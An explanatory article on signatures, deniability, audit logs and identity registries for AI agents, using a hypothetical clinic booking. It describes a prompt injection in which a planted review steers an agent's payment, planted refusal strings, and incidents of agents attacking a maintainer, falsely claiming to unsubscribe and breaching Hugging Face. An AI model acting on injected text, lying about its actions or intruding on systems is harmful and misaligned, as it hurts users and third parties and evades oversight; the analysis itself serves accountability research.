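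Ana's clinic might also be in another country. Suppose that country has weak courts and her agent is registered in her own country, which has strong ones. He and colleagues think her country must then refuse the clinic's request for her name unless the request meets her country's standards of due process. The clinic could hold a valid signature on her deposit and have no way of learning who she is, so it might stop accepting foreign agents. He and colleagues predict that the agent economy will split between countries with strong courts and countries with weak ones.

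## Ways to limit who can be convinced and for how long

The clinic that treats Ana has to know who she is, so hiding her name helps only up to a point. Other designs identify the sender but limit whom the proof can convince, how long it lasts or how much of a message it reveals. A MAC is less selective, because it leaves the clinic unable to convince either a court or Ana's employer.

### Signing for one recipient

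With a designated-verifier signature, the sender chooses one recipient when signing, and only that recipient has a reason to believe the signature. Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo described the idea in 1996.

The two-member ring signatures in Shakib and colleagues' protocol work this way, because either member could have signed. In a simple version, Ana's agent has a private key a and a public key A = gᵃ, and the clinic has c and C = gᶜ. Exponents wrap around at a prime q. To sign m:

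1. The agent invents the clinic's half. It picks random numbers v and z and computes W = gᶻ · C⁻ᵛ.
2. It starts its own half by picking a random r and computing R = gʳ.
3. It computes e = H(m, R, W) and sets u = e − v mod q.
4. It computes y = r + u·a mod q and sends m with the signature (u, v, y, z).

The clinic recomputes R as gʸ · A⁻ᵘ and W as gᶻ · C⁻ᵛ, then checks that u + v equals H(m, R, W) mod q. The agent could fake the clinic's half because it chose v before computing W. The hash then determines u, and finding the matching y requires the agent's private key, a.

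The clinic can make the same kind of signature by inventing the agent's half and using c for its own. For example, let g = 2, q = 11, a = 3 and c = 7, with multiplication modulo 23. If the agent picks v = 4, z = 9 and r = 5, it gets W = 8 and R = 9. If the hash is 10, then u = 6, y = 1, and the signature is (6, 4, 1, 9). If the clinic instead picks u = 6, y = 1 and a random number 3 for its own half, it also gets R = 9 and W = 8, and produces the same signature. A judge can't tell which of them made it, however powerful the judge's computer.

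Unlike a MAC, this needs no shared key, so the agent can send a single message to a clinic it has never contacted, but it needs the clinic's public key. Specter and colleagues say this requirement rules the method out for ordinary email, because a mail server often doesn't know where a message will end up after forwarding. Ana's agent normally knows which clinic it is writing to, but it would have the same problem with a booking platform that picks the clinic later. The agent should also encrypt the signature, since an eavesdropper who trusts the clinic not to forge messages would be convinced by it.

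Jain and colleagues suggest designating a whole group, so that only its members can authenticate what other members write. They also suggest that AI developers could use the technique to control who can verify a model's output in a given context. Both ideas are proposals, and Shakib's and Katsumata's teams reported ring-signature timings for key exchanges, not for working agents.

### Proof for a moderator and nobody else

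A designated-verifier signature leaves the recipient of a threat or a false promise with nothing to show anyone. Message franking adds one more party who can check, usually a moderator. Facebook introduced it for encrypted conversations in Messenger. In outline:

1. The sender's app picks a random key f and computes a commitment, MAC(f, m). It encrypts m and f for the recipient and sends the commitment alongside.
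2. Facebook can't read the message. It computes a tag over the commitment, the sender, the recipient and the time, using a secret key of its own.
3. The recipient's app decrypts m and f and rejects the message if they don't match the commitment.
4. To report abuse, the recipient sends Facebook m, f and the tag. Facebook recalculates both values and knows who sent the message.

Only Facebook can check the tag, and Facebook could have invented it, so a leaked report proves nothing to an outsider. The method requires the platform to see who is writing to whom, so it fails when Signal hides the sender from its own servers.

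*Asymmetric Message Franking* (Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement. The moderator has a private key j and publishes M = gʲ. Ana's agent picks a random number s and sends E = gˢ and J = Mˢ. The agent also sends a zero-knowledge proof, tied to the message, that it knows *either* its own private key *or* a number x for which J = gˣ.

The moderator checks that Eʲ equals J. If it does, nobody without j could feasibly have found x, so whoever made the proof must have had the agent's private key. Anyone without that key can still make a fake with a valid proof by choosing x first, setting J = gˣ and picking E at random. Only someone with j can tell that Eʲ doesn't equal J.

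The clinic needs to know that the moderator would accept the message, but it can't check J itself, so the proof has another part that the clinic checks with its own private key. The clinic can fake that part too, so it can fabricate messages that would fool Ana's employer but not the moderator. The moderator can also fabricate messages, because it has j, so it can't prove to anyone else that a message is genuine. A court relying on the moderator's result has to trust the moderator or hold j itself.

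*Hecate*, by Issa, Alhaddad and Varia, presents a later construction that is faster and more secure. *Mild Asymmetric Message Franking* (2024) objects that some existing schemes let the moderator check every message, legal or not. Under such a scheme, a moderator who obtained the clinic's whole archive could authenticate Ana's harmless enquiries along with any disputed message. The paper proposes a scheme that lets the moderator check only illegal messages.

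The designers had chats between people in mind. Agents that meet on the open web have no common platform to act as moderator. Ana's agent and the clinic would therefore have to choose a moderator before they start, perhaps a consumer arbitration service, and both would need its public key.

### Deniable to whom?

Yadav and colleagues wrote that making a message both deniable and non-repudiable "is infeasible". This follows from their definitions, under which a message is deniable only if the recipient can't prove its origin to *any* third party.

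However, the definitions treat all third parties alike, and it is more useful to consider one audience at a time. A message is provable to an audience if that audience would reject anything the accuser could have fabricated. It is deniable if the accuser could have fabricated something that the audience can't tell from the real thing. A message can't be both provable and deniable to the same audience, but it can be provable to one and deniable to another if they have different keys. With asymmetric franking, the clinic can fabricate messages that fool Ana's employer but none that fool the moderator, so the same message is deniable to the employer and provable to the moderator. Tyagi and colleagues set out to achieve this combination.

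The Romanian trafficking case is still a real conflict, because the woman and the suspect care about the same audience, the court. If the suspect had feared only blackmailers or the press, franking with a court-appointed moderator would have met both needs. Ana's position is closer to that hypothetical, because she wants to keep proof from her employer, while the clinic wants to be able to convince a court.

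Audiences can still talk to each other. If the moderator announces that Ana's message is genuine and her employer trusts the moderator, the employer will believe it. Specter and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. They assume that people judge a stolen message on evidence, without taking anyone's word for it.

### Signatures that stop working

The same audience can also have proof today and lose it tomorrow. KeyForge, which Specter and his co-authors designed to replace DKIM's lasting email signatures, gives everyone proof for about half an hour. It works like this:

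1. A mail server has one public key, valid for two years, and a master private key. From the master key it can derive a key for each year, from that a key for each month, and so on down to every 15-minute slot.
2. The server signs each email with the key for the slot that will be current 15 minutes later. An email sent at 10:07 gets the key for 10:15 to 10:30.
3. The receiving server looks up the public key and checks the signature.
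4. At 10:35, five minutes after the slot ends, the sending server publishes the slot's key. Anyone can now sign any text as if the server had sent it at 10:07.

Under these settings, a signature becomes forgeable between 20 and 35 minutes after the server makes it. A published key doesn't help anyone forge signatures for later slots. To save space, the server can publish a month's key once the month is over instead of some 3,000 slot keys, because anyone can derive the slot keys from it. In the 2019 version of the paper, a flat list of keys for two years grows to about 4.5 megabytes, while a tree with four levels never needs more than 4 kilobytes.

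On a 2017 laptop, KeyForge took about 1.4 milliseconds to sign a message and about 32 milliseconds to verify one, once the software had stored the values it reuses. Its signatures need 42% less bandwidth per message than DKIM's usual ones. Slow delivery is a bigger worry. Of 48,246 stolen Podesta emails with readable timestamps, 897 (about 2%) took more than 15 minutes to arrive. Mail servers may keep retrying for days, so KeyForge needs special arrangements for late messages.

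KeyForge protects Ana from a thief who copies an old mailbox. It doesn't protect her from someone who reads the clinic's mail as it arrives and passes it on at once. It also doesn't help if the clinic puts a hash of each signed email into a transparency log within minutes. The log's receipt would show that the signature existed before the key became public, when only Ana's mail server could have made it. An audit system that registers signed messages promptly, as the IETF draft recommends for consequential records, would therefore keep the signatures convincing after the key is public.

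To resist live leaks, Specter and his colleagues extended KeyForge into KeyForge+, in which the clinic can ask Ana's mail server for a forged email from Ana, addressed only to the clinic. Someone who leaks the clinic's mail then proves that they have access to the mailbox, but not that any particular email is real. This complicates the system, since it requires extra messages between servers and a separate signature for each recipient's domain. Specter and his colleagues show that some interaction is unavoidable, because no one-way email protocol can both let recipients verify the sender and resist live leaks. They also built TimeForge, in which signatures expire without anyone publishing keys. Each signature proves that the signer has either a valid signature or a timestamp from after the deadline. TimeForge relies on a trustworthy source of timestamps and needs 841 bytes per signature,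 compared with 256 for DKIM.

They tested the software with a standard mail server but not with agents, and their code repository, keyforgery's *KeyForge and Timeforge*, describes the protocols as experimental. The design might suit agents better than email, because an agent that gets no reply can sign its message again. The sender can also set different expiry times for different kinds of message. For example, Ana's enquiries could expire within an hour while her acceptance of the price remained valid permanently.

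### Logs that don't contain the conversation

Audit logs, by contrast, exist to preserve evidence. Kühlewind and Birkholz devote a section of their IETF draft to the privacy risk. An agent's records can reveal what the user wanted, how the agent reasoned and what data it handled, and a transparency log may expose them to many more people than took part in the conversation.

Their main remedy is to register only a hash of the conversation and keep the conversation itself elsewhere, under the operator's control. They recommend the same for tool outputs. Where a record must include the content, they want the format to support encrypting it for a particular auditor.

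The message behind a plain hash can be easy to guess. Suppose the log contains the hash of a standard sentence giving Ana's treatment, date and price. With 200 possible treatments, 60 dates and 100 prices, a laptop can hash all 1.2 million possible sentences in about a second. The operator should therefore add a long random number r to the message m and register h = H(r ‖ m). Nobody can guess m from h without r, and nobody can later find a different message that matches h. If the operator deletes m and r, the entry becomes meaningless, which is useful in a log that doesn't allow deletion. But the operator can also destroy evidence against itself this way, unless the other side kept a copy.

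This limits who can read the record, but not who can be convinced by it. Anyone who obtains m and r can show others that they match the signed log entry, and an auditor who decrypts a signed record can pass it on. To prevent this, the agent would have to use a signature that only the auditor can rely on.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also admit that registration alone reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time, even if the entry is only a hash, because the log's receipt ties the entry to a place in the log. If Ana's employer could link an entry to her agent and to a clinic with a well-known speciality, hiding the text would do little to protect her privacy. An operator could combine an hour's records in a Merkle tree and register only the root. This would hide single interactions, but it would also give the operator an hour to alter the records.

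The identifiers that connect the records also leak information. When Ana's agent contacts a clinic, the accompanying audit data can show roughly how large the task is, who has already worked on it and how the steps fit together. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that companies already use similar data from ordinary software to profile accounts. They suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it. At the boundary between two organisations, the sender could replace the list of earlier participants with a code that only its own audit store can translate. An investigator would then need the sender's cooperation to identify those participants, which weakens the log when the sender is the suspect.

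The draft leaves the rules on redaction and retention to later documents. It is a design for agents, without measurements.

### Proving that an action followed a rule

Sometimes the clinic doesn't need to see a record at all. It needs to know that Ana's agent was allowed to accept 2,000 euros, and it has no business knowing that she would have paid 2,300. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that agents attach a short proof that an action obeys an agreed rule:

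1. Someone, such as the operator of the receiving system, writes the rule as a logical formula.
2. A compiler turns the formula and the public details of the action into an equation over polynomials.
3. The agent, or a program working for it, proves that it knows private data w that satisfies the equation.
4. The receiving system checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails.

The translation makes a rule equal zero when the action obeys it and a positive number otherwise. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Take the rule that payee p must be the clinic, k, and the deposit d must be 100 or 200 euros. It becomes

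(p − k)² + (d − 100)² · (d − 200)² = 0.

A deposit of 200 euros to the clinic gives zero. A deposit of 250 euros gives 56,250,000, and the agent can't produce a valid proof.

With the zero-knowledge option, the proof hides w. Ana could sign H(r ‖ L), where L is her limit of 2,300 euros, and give L and r to her agent. The agent would then prove that it knows values of L and r that match the signed hash, and that L is at least 2,000. Without Ana's signature on the hash, the agent could make up a limit high enough to cover the price.

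The certificate records the rule, the action, the public data, the settings of the proof system and the proof. Any outsider can check it, so the proof is transferable, but it establishes very little. Gabbay cautions that a valid proof doesn't show that the rule was sensible or that the compiler translated it correctly. "Choose a good clinic" is harder to write as a formula than "pay no more than 2,300 euros". The certificate also doesn't show who acted, so the clinic would still want a signature on the deposit.

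Unlike KeyForge and franking, this proposal was designed for agents, but it is the least developed. Gabbay gives the mathematics and small examples, and lists measuring the proofs' overhead among the remaining tasks.

### Ana's booking as a mixture

Ana's agent and the clinic can combine several of these tools without relying on anything experimental:

1. They exchange enquiries, offers and counter-offers with MACs.
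2. When they agree, they write down the final terms T: the treatment, the price of 2,000 euros, the date, the deposit and a cancellation fee. They choose a random number r and compute h = H(r ‖ T). Both keep T and r.
3. Both sign a short statement with a booking number, the clinic's name, the deposit of 200 euros and h.
4. The agent pays, and the clinic signs a receipt with the same booking number.
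5. Once the time for disputes has passed, both delete T and r.

The signed statement doesn't mention the treatment, but neither side can change the terms behind it.

| Dispute | Evidence | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic denies receiving the deposit | The clinic's signed receipt and the bank's record | Ana can prove that she paid |
| The clinic says the price was 2,400 euros | T and r, which match the hash the clinic signed | Ana can prove that it was 2,000 euros |
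| Ana denies agreeing to the cancellation fee | T, r and the signature of Ana's agent | The clinic can prove that the agent's key accepted the fee |
| Ana says the clinic's agent promised a free follow-up, which isn't in T | Messages with MACs | Ana has no cryptographic proof |
| The clinic says Ana's agent offered up to 2,300 euros | Messages with MACs | The clinic has no cryptographic proof |

To settle the price, Ana would have to show the court all of T, including the treatment. The agents can avoid this by hashing each term separately, with its own random number, and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree. Ana could then reveal only the price.

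If Ana's agent loses r, she depends on the clinic to produce it, and the clinic may prefer not to. Her provider should keep a backup, or the two agents could leave an encrypted copy of T and r with an arbitrator.

The mixture's hash protects Ana from people who see only the signed statement, but not from the clinic. Until the clinic deletes T and r, it can show them to her employer along with the statement, and the employer can check everything that a court could. To prevent this, the agents could leave h out of the statement and authenticate T with asymmetric franking, naming an arbitrator as the moderator. The clinic could then prove the terms only to the arbitrator, although the signed deposit would still show that Ana's agent had paid a clinic. However, Ana could no longer prove the price directly to a court, and both sides would depend on the arbitrator to be honest and still in business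 when they have a dispute.

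## Whether a valid signature leads to the person responsible

Suppose a dispute does reach the arbitrator. The clinic produces a signed acceptance of 2,000 euros, the signature verifies, and Ana says she never agreed to that price. The arbitrator knows only that somebody or something used a particular key. To hold Ana to the price, the arbitrator must also establish that her agent used the key, that the agent was working for her, that she had authorised it to accept, and that she meant it to accept an offer like this one. Any of these inferences can be wrong even if the signature is valid.

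### From the key to the agent

The agent may have no key of its own. Users commonly give agents their passwords, or run them on a laptop under their own user account, and services then record the agent's actions as the user's. NIST says that shared credentials are a particular problem in fields that depend on non-repudiation, such as financial transactions and the sharing of health information. Ana's booking involves both. If her agent logs in to the clinic's site as Ana, she can't show that it accepted the price without her. She can also blame the agent for an acceptance she typed herself, and the clinic can't prove otherwise.

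The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent ask its user for more information partway through a task. NIST points out that an agent could use this feature to get the user's login details and then impersonate the user. The protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way, but a careless or hostile developer can ignore it.

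An agent with its own key can still lose it to a thief. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes an audit system for groups of AI agents and robots, and its proofs assume that nobody ever steals a signing key. Even rare thefts can make disputed signatures unreliable, because owners are more likely to dispute signatures made with stolen keys than genuine ones. Suppose thieves make one in every thousand signatures, and owners dispute all of those, plus one in every thousand genuine signatures through forgetfulness or dishonesty. Out of a million signatures, owners would dispute 1,000 made by thieves and 999 genuine ones. Although 99.9% of all the signatures would be genuine, only about half of those that reach an arbitrator would be.

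Several agents may also share one key, as sub-agents can in He et al.'s system. Suppose Ana's agent starts one sub-agent to compare prices and another to make bookings, and both use the same key. If the first accepts an offer that it should only have reported, the signature alone doesn't show which sub-agent accepted it.

Registering every sub-agent centrally would be impractical. In their proposals for agent infrastructure, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want identifiers to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as 20 years. The parent agent could instead create a new key for each sub-agent and sign a statement giving that key part of the parent's authority. If the parent keeps the keys separate, the clinic could then see which sub-agent accepted the offer and follow the statement back to the parent.

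### Which agent was it?

Even with separate keys, it can be unclear what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, works with models from other companies, and consults an outside mapping service that runs on more AIs. Three months later, the FBI visits the user because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist. One AI that identified itself as a particular build of the assistant had authorised a proposed route, but nobody admits to running it.

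Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human principal, which is what Ana's clinic needs. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can penalise the right one directly. They expect thick identity to become necessary because agents already make many decisions that no human reviews, and a penalty can't deter an agent if a different one receives it.

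Their solution to both is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Each A-corp has a digital certificate, and the law would treat a contract or payment as the company's only if it carried that certificate. Certified actions would therefore lead to identifiable owners. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from self-interest. The AIs in charge would need the company's money and computing power for their own goals, so they would be careful about giving control to AIs with different goals. Companies that chose badly would run out of resources. Nobody has tested this prediction, but according to Hadfield and colleagues, Argentina's Congress is considering a bill to create companies of this general kind, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026.

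An A-corp would be useful for contracts, because the other side can insist on seeing the certificate. It would help less with the break-in that opens the article. An AI that breaks into a contractor's network has no reason to present a certificate, and without one nothing connects the intrusion to the company's owners.

Srinivasan (2026), writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, wants lawmakers to require systems that can trace actions across providers before accidents force courts to improvise. The legal rules now taking shape assume a single agent with a developer, a deployer and a user, although agents from different providers already work together.

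### The wrong principal

Investigators who know which agent acted may still find the wrong person in the register. He and colleagues expect fraudsters to pay, coerce or impersonate real people to get their agents registered, because earlier real-name systems all produced black markets in verified accounts. Their design makes this fraud easier than it needs to be, because someone who passes the face and identity check once can register any number of agents. Each later registration confirms that the person still consents but doesn't verify their identity again.

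If one of those agents defrauds the clinic, the two agencies will do their jobs correctly and lead the police to someone who sold their identity for a small fee. The police then have to find the fraudster through ordinary detective work. Repeating the face check for every agent would make the trade more expensive, but it would also inconvenience honest users like Ana. A-corps could have the same problem, since a fraudster could pay someone else to be the registered owner.

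He and colleagues describe registration as the point at which a person knowingly accepts accountability for an agent. This fits Ana, who registers because she wants clinics to deal with her. But registration is voluntary, and someone who runs a harmful agent without registering it is just as responsible for it and harder to find.

### Planted instructions

Now suppose there is no problem with the key, the agent or the principal, and Ana has authorised her agent to pay up to 2,300 euros. While comparing clinics, the agent reads a page of patient reviews. One review includes an instruction for AI systems to accept any price below 2,300 euros without bargaining. The agent treats the instruction as if it came from Ana, agrees to pay 2,250 euros, and signs.

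Security researchers call this prompt injection. The clinic's checks all succeed, because the right agent used the right key and stayed within its limit. The limit caps the damage, since the clinic would have refused a signed acceptance of 3,000 euros. But staying within the limit doesn't show that Ana wanted to pay 2,250 euros when she could have had the treatment for 2,000.

Text on a web page can affect an AI that was only supposed to read it. In February 2026, the software developer Scott Shambaugh found that chatbots often stopped partway through when asked to research a particular AI agent. Shambaugh blamed their safety filters, but commenters on The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* said people had filled the agent's public pages with a string of characters that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue.

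The person who wrote the hostile review has no key in Ana's system and signed nothing. Du and Chen assume that agents influence one another only through a recorded channel, and they accept that anyone who relies on the record cannot see an instruction that came from outside it. If Ana's agent keeps a trustworthy copy of every page it reads, an investigator can find the sentence and see that the acceptance came right after it. That copy would help Ana more than the signature does, but it would also reveal which treatments she had been reading about.

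An agent can drift from its instructions even without an attacker. A reader who commented on the NIST post pointed out that an agent may switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a different route to its goal. Even if every identity is known and every permission is valid, it may be unclear whether the agent is still doing what its user asked.

### Approval by habit

One way to establish what Ana meant is to ask her before the agent does anything important. The minutes of an April meeting, W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), describe a demonstration of how this could work. W3C develops standards for the web, and the meeting was of its community group on digital credentials. Dylan Hobbs of the identity company Vouched used a test program in place of an agent to buy a hammer from a simulated shop:

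1. The program searched for hammers, which needed no permission.
2. It tried to check out, and the shop's software blocked the request and returned a link.
3. The link opened a page that showed which agent wanted to use which tool, and what permissions it was asking for.
4. Hobbs clicked to approve, which created a signed credential giving the agent that permission for a limited time.
5. The program tried again, and the order went through.

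The credential is good evidence that someone approved the purchase. (The search for hammers also left a signed proof, which supporters of deniable enquiries would object to.) How much the credential reveals about intent depends on how carefully people read such pages. Users learn to click "allow" without reading when an agent asks too often. NIST compares this problem to a known attack on login systems, in which criminals send a victim repeated authentication requests until the victim accepts one to make them stop.

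A log could record both an approval and its circumstances. If Ana approved twelve requests in a minute, an arbitrator should give the twelfth approval very little weight. Her approval would be much stronger evidence if the request named the clinic, the price and the cancellation fee, and she left it open for three minutes before approving it. NIST mentions another approach, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions in advance. The user is interrupted less often but has to foresee what the agent might do.

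### What a complete log would still leave open

Investigators who suspect a planted instruction or a careless click will check the logs. These may be incomplete if the agent kept its own logs, a service refused to record its part, or the operators colluded.

Du and Chen study how much a signed record can prove when some of the parties are dishonest. In their system, each message carries its author's signature and lists the earlier messages it acts on. If someone deletes a message that has a delivery receipt or that later messages refer to, the system reports it as missing. A service that refused to take part from the beginning would leave the system much less to detect.

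The system then grades how much each party contributed to a harm. It looks for a smallest set X of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding another set W as it actually was. Everyone who wrote a message in X gets the grade

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of messages in the sets. If a single message was decisive, its author gets 1. If two messages were each enough to cause the harm, removing only one would change nothing, so X contains both and each author gets ½. The system checks its answer by rerunning the episode without those messages. It can do this exactly only if the operator has fixed the models and every other source of randomness. With a commercial model that runs on a provider's servers, as Ana's agent probably does, it has to rerun the episode many times and compare the results statistically.

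Dishonest parties can manipulate the grade without forging anything. Suppose a clinic wants an excuse to cancel another patient's appointment. It instructs its agent to cancel if Ana's agent asks about that date, and to give her enquiry as the reason. Without the enquiry, the other patient would have kept the appointment, so Ana's agent gets a grade of 1. Du and Chen say no record can prevent this. As a safeguard, they treat causing a harm and being at fault as separate findings. An agent is at fault only if its own signed messages also broke a duty registered in advance, and asking about a date wouldn't normally break one.

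This protects Ana's agent, but gives whoever writes the duties a lot of influence. When Du and Chen kept the causes of their test incidents the same and changed only the duties, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. An agent can also fail by doing nothing, which leaves no signature. In 58.7% of the records in Who&When, a set of failures by teams of AI agents, an agent responsible for checking or coordinating the work stayed silent through the decisive mistake.

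Language models have been poor at working out who caused a failure, even when given the log. In the tests that Du and Chen cite, the best methods for Who&When named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Stronger models may do better now. Du and Chen's own tests used older open models, which accused someone in all 300 simulated accidents without a culprit, although the instructions allowed them to answer "none". The audit system accused nobody in those accidents. On real mistakes by teams of models solving school maths problems, it cut the error in assigning responsibility from 0.589 to 0.159. However, those agents all used the recorded channel, and Ana's agent and the clinics share no such channel.

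### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, according to Willison (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement that was clearly the work of an AI, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

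Nobody knew who ran the agent. With help from a reader, Shambaugh reconstructed its activity from public data on GitHub, the site where it had submitted the code. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published its attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that it was acting on its own, but the data didn't help identify the owner. He then invited the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove they ran the agent by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Much like a signature from an unregistered key, this check would have shown that someone controlled the account without revealing their name.

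The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder. In an explanation that Shambaugh later quoted on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a social experiment and said they had supervised the agent very little. When it told them about comments on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

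Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent had written the post on its own initiative, 20% likely that the operator had directed or approved it, and 5% likely that a human had pretended to be an agent. Shambaugh also cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though it is unclear whether this includes people who told real agents what to post.

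A signature would have helped with part of this. If GitHub had required agents to sign their code with a key tied to a verified person, the code could have been traced to someone from the first day. Signatures from the model companies alone would have been less useful, because each company had seen only part of the agent's work.

But no signature could have settled whether the operator ordered the attack, since the agent would have signed the post either way. To settle that, Shambaugh would have needed a record of the operator's messages to the agent that the operator couldn't edit afterwards. The history of the agent's "soul document", a text file that described its personality, would have helped too. It included the instruction "Don't stand down", but the agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator didn't know when that line had appeared. A hash chain of the file's versions, with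 copies outside the operator's control, would have shown when the line was added and what else changed at the same time, though not necessarily who wrote it.

All of this assumes that the operator agrees to sign and keep records, but someone who sets up an agent to harass people has good reason to refuse.

### An intruder and a break-in

The W3C group that watched the hammer demonstration had just had trouble with an agent on its mailing list. The list already banned bots, but this one got past the ban and replied to many messages. Joe Andrieu, a participant, emailed the bot and asked it to unsubscribe. It replied that it had, but it hadn't, and the group's chairs had to remove it with help from W3C staff. The chairs then reminded members that everything they post must be their own writing.

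The chairs could remove the bot without knowing who ran it. A rule that agents must sign their messages wouldn't have kept it out, because an unsigned message from an agent looks like one from a person. To enforce the rule, the chairs would have had to ask every human member for proof as well.

A more serious case followed in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company didn't know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

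OpenAI had been slow to realise this. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that the company contacted Hugging Face about the breach on the day it was announced, apparently without suspecting its own agents. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke login credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then understood that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

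Signed requests would have been little use here, because an agent that breaks into a system with someone else's credentials won't identify itself. The two companies found the answer by comparing their records, and only because OpenAI was willing to ask. This supports logging agents' actions more than signing every message. The case also shows that an operator can have the relevant records for days without recognising what its agents have done.

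### Refusing agents that won't sign

Hadfield and colleagues accept that investigators eventually traced the Hugging Face attack, but they expect later ones to be harder to trace, particularly if the attackers cover their tracks or an AI runs without any human principal. They propose identifiers that work like licence plates, which reveal little by themselves but can be traced to a vehicle's owner through a registry. An agent would register with a third party that knows its principal. A service dealing with the agent could choose to ignore its identity, confirm only that it was registered, or ask for details such as the models it uses and what it may do.

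The checks would become stricter as the stakes rose. People need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and Hadfield and her co-authors would similarly require more checks before an agent could open an account, rent AI chips or synthesise biological material. They think companies could start doing this without new legislation.

A good reply to the objection that bad operators won't sign is that services can refuse to deal with them. If the clinic had reserved dates only for registered agents, it might have avoided many of its ten empty appointments. Once the registry revokes an agent's credential, a service can also refuse that agent's next request.

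Refusal works when an agent needs something from a service that checks identity. The agent that attacked Shambaugh needed only somewhere to publish, and if GitHub had turned it away, another host might have accepted it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't ask for permission. Refusal also depends on recognising agents, which is hard when an agent logs in with its user's password. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity checks could burden people who have to prove that they are not agents.

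Supporters of signing can also argue that imperfect evidence narrows the search. A person who sold their identity may be able to tell the police who bought it. If a key is shared, the suspects are one principal's agents rather than every agent on the internet, and if it was stolen, investigators have a device to examine. In an ordinary dispute, the arbitrator can combine the signature with other facts. If Ana denies accepting the price, but the deposit came from her account and she arrived on the agreed day, her denial isn't very convincing.

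It is hard to say how much signing narrows the search in practice. Hadfield and colleagues cite Cloudflare figures that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have increased by over 1,700%. They don't say what share of those requests are signed, or how often a signature has led anyone to a responsible person. For the Chinese system, He and colleagues intend to report whether agents actually sign their actions, but they have set no date. Neither of the two best-documented cases of 2026 was traced through a signature. The matplotlib operator confessed, and OpenAI recognised its own agents' work.

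## Whether deniability protects people in practice

Leaving messages unsigned can also fail to protect Ana. Suppose the clinic shows her employer the messages in which her agent bargained over the treatment. The agent authenticated them with MACs, so Ana can truthfully say that the clinic could have written them all. That helps her only if the employer takes the possibility seriously. Since 2023, researchers have studied how people react to such denials, using court records, mock jurors and an altered version of Signal.

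### Deniable chats in court

Yadav and colleagues searched a legal database for US judges' opinions in which WhatsApp chats might have served as evidence. WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol, so its messages are deniable in the cryptographic sense. The search produced 228 cases, which two researchers and a senior law student sorted by how much the chat mattered. In 73, WhatsApp came up for a reason other than evidence, such as notifying someone of a lawsuit. In 79 of the other 155, the chat alone could have determined whether one side's case succeeded, and in 76 it only supported other evidence. No judge rejected a chat because someone might have forged it, and nobody based an argument on cryptographic deniability.

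Some defendants did dispute the messages. In *United States v. Ojimba*, the defendant objected that many were incomplete and that hackers could tamper with WhatsApp. The court overruled the objection because he had no persuasive evidence, but left him free to challenge the messages before the jury. In *United States v. Ozbirn*, an analyst recovered messages from the sender's phone that were nearly identical to the recipients' screenshots. Ana could have the same problem if she denied that an offer was made and it was still in her agent's records.

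Swiss courts have been just as willing to accept chats. *Real-World Deniability in Messaging*, by Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan, examines 341 criminal decisions that mentioned WhatsApp, 140 of which used its messages as evidence. A party disputed the messages in only two of those 140, and lost both times. In the first, a woman denied writing the messages and suggested that someone had altered the documents or changed the sender's name. The judges found this unconvincing and refused to have the phones examined, adding that even a result in her favour wouldn't have changed their ruling. In the second, a man said that someone had impersonated him from a new number. The judges concluded from the content of the messages that he must have written them, and thought the plot he described too Machiavellian to believe.

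Collins and colleagues conclude that deniability seems irrelevant in the courts of both countries, but the cases support a narrower conclusion. As far as these records show, no lawyer has put the cryptographic argument to a judge with an expert to explain it, so its success rate is unknown. The samples also include only written decisions, so they leave out disputes that the parties settled and any prosecutions that officials dropped because their only evidence was an unsigned chat. The Swiss sample includes only decisions in French and Italian, although most Swiss people speak German. None of the US cases involved digital signatures, so they can't show whether signed chats would have done more damage. In the 2014 debate among cryptographers, dkg complained that courts had rarely tested signatures, and they have still rarely tested deniability.

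### A judge who sees the whole phone

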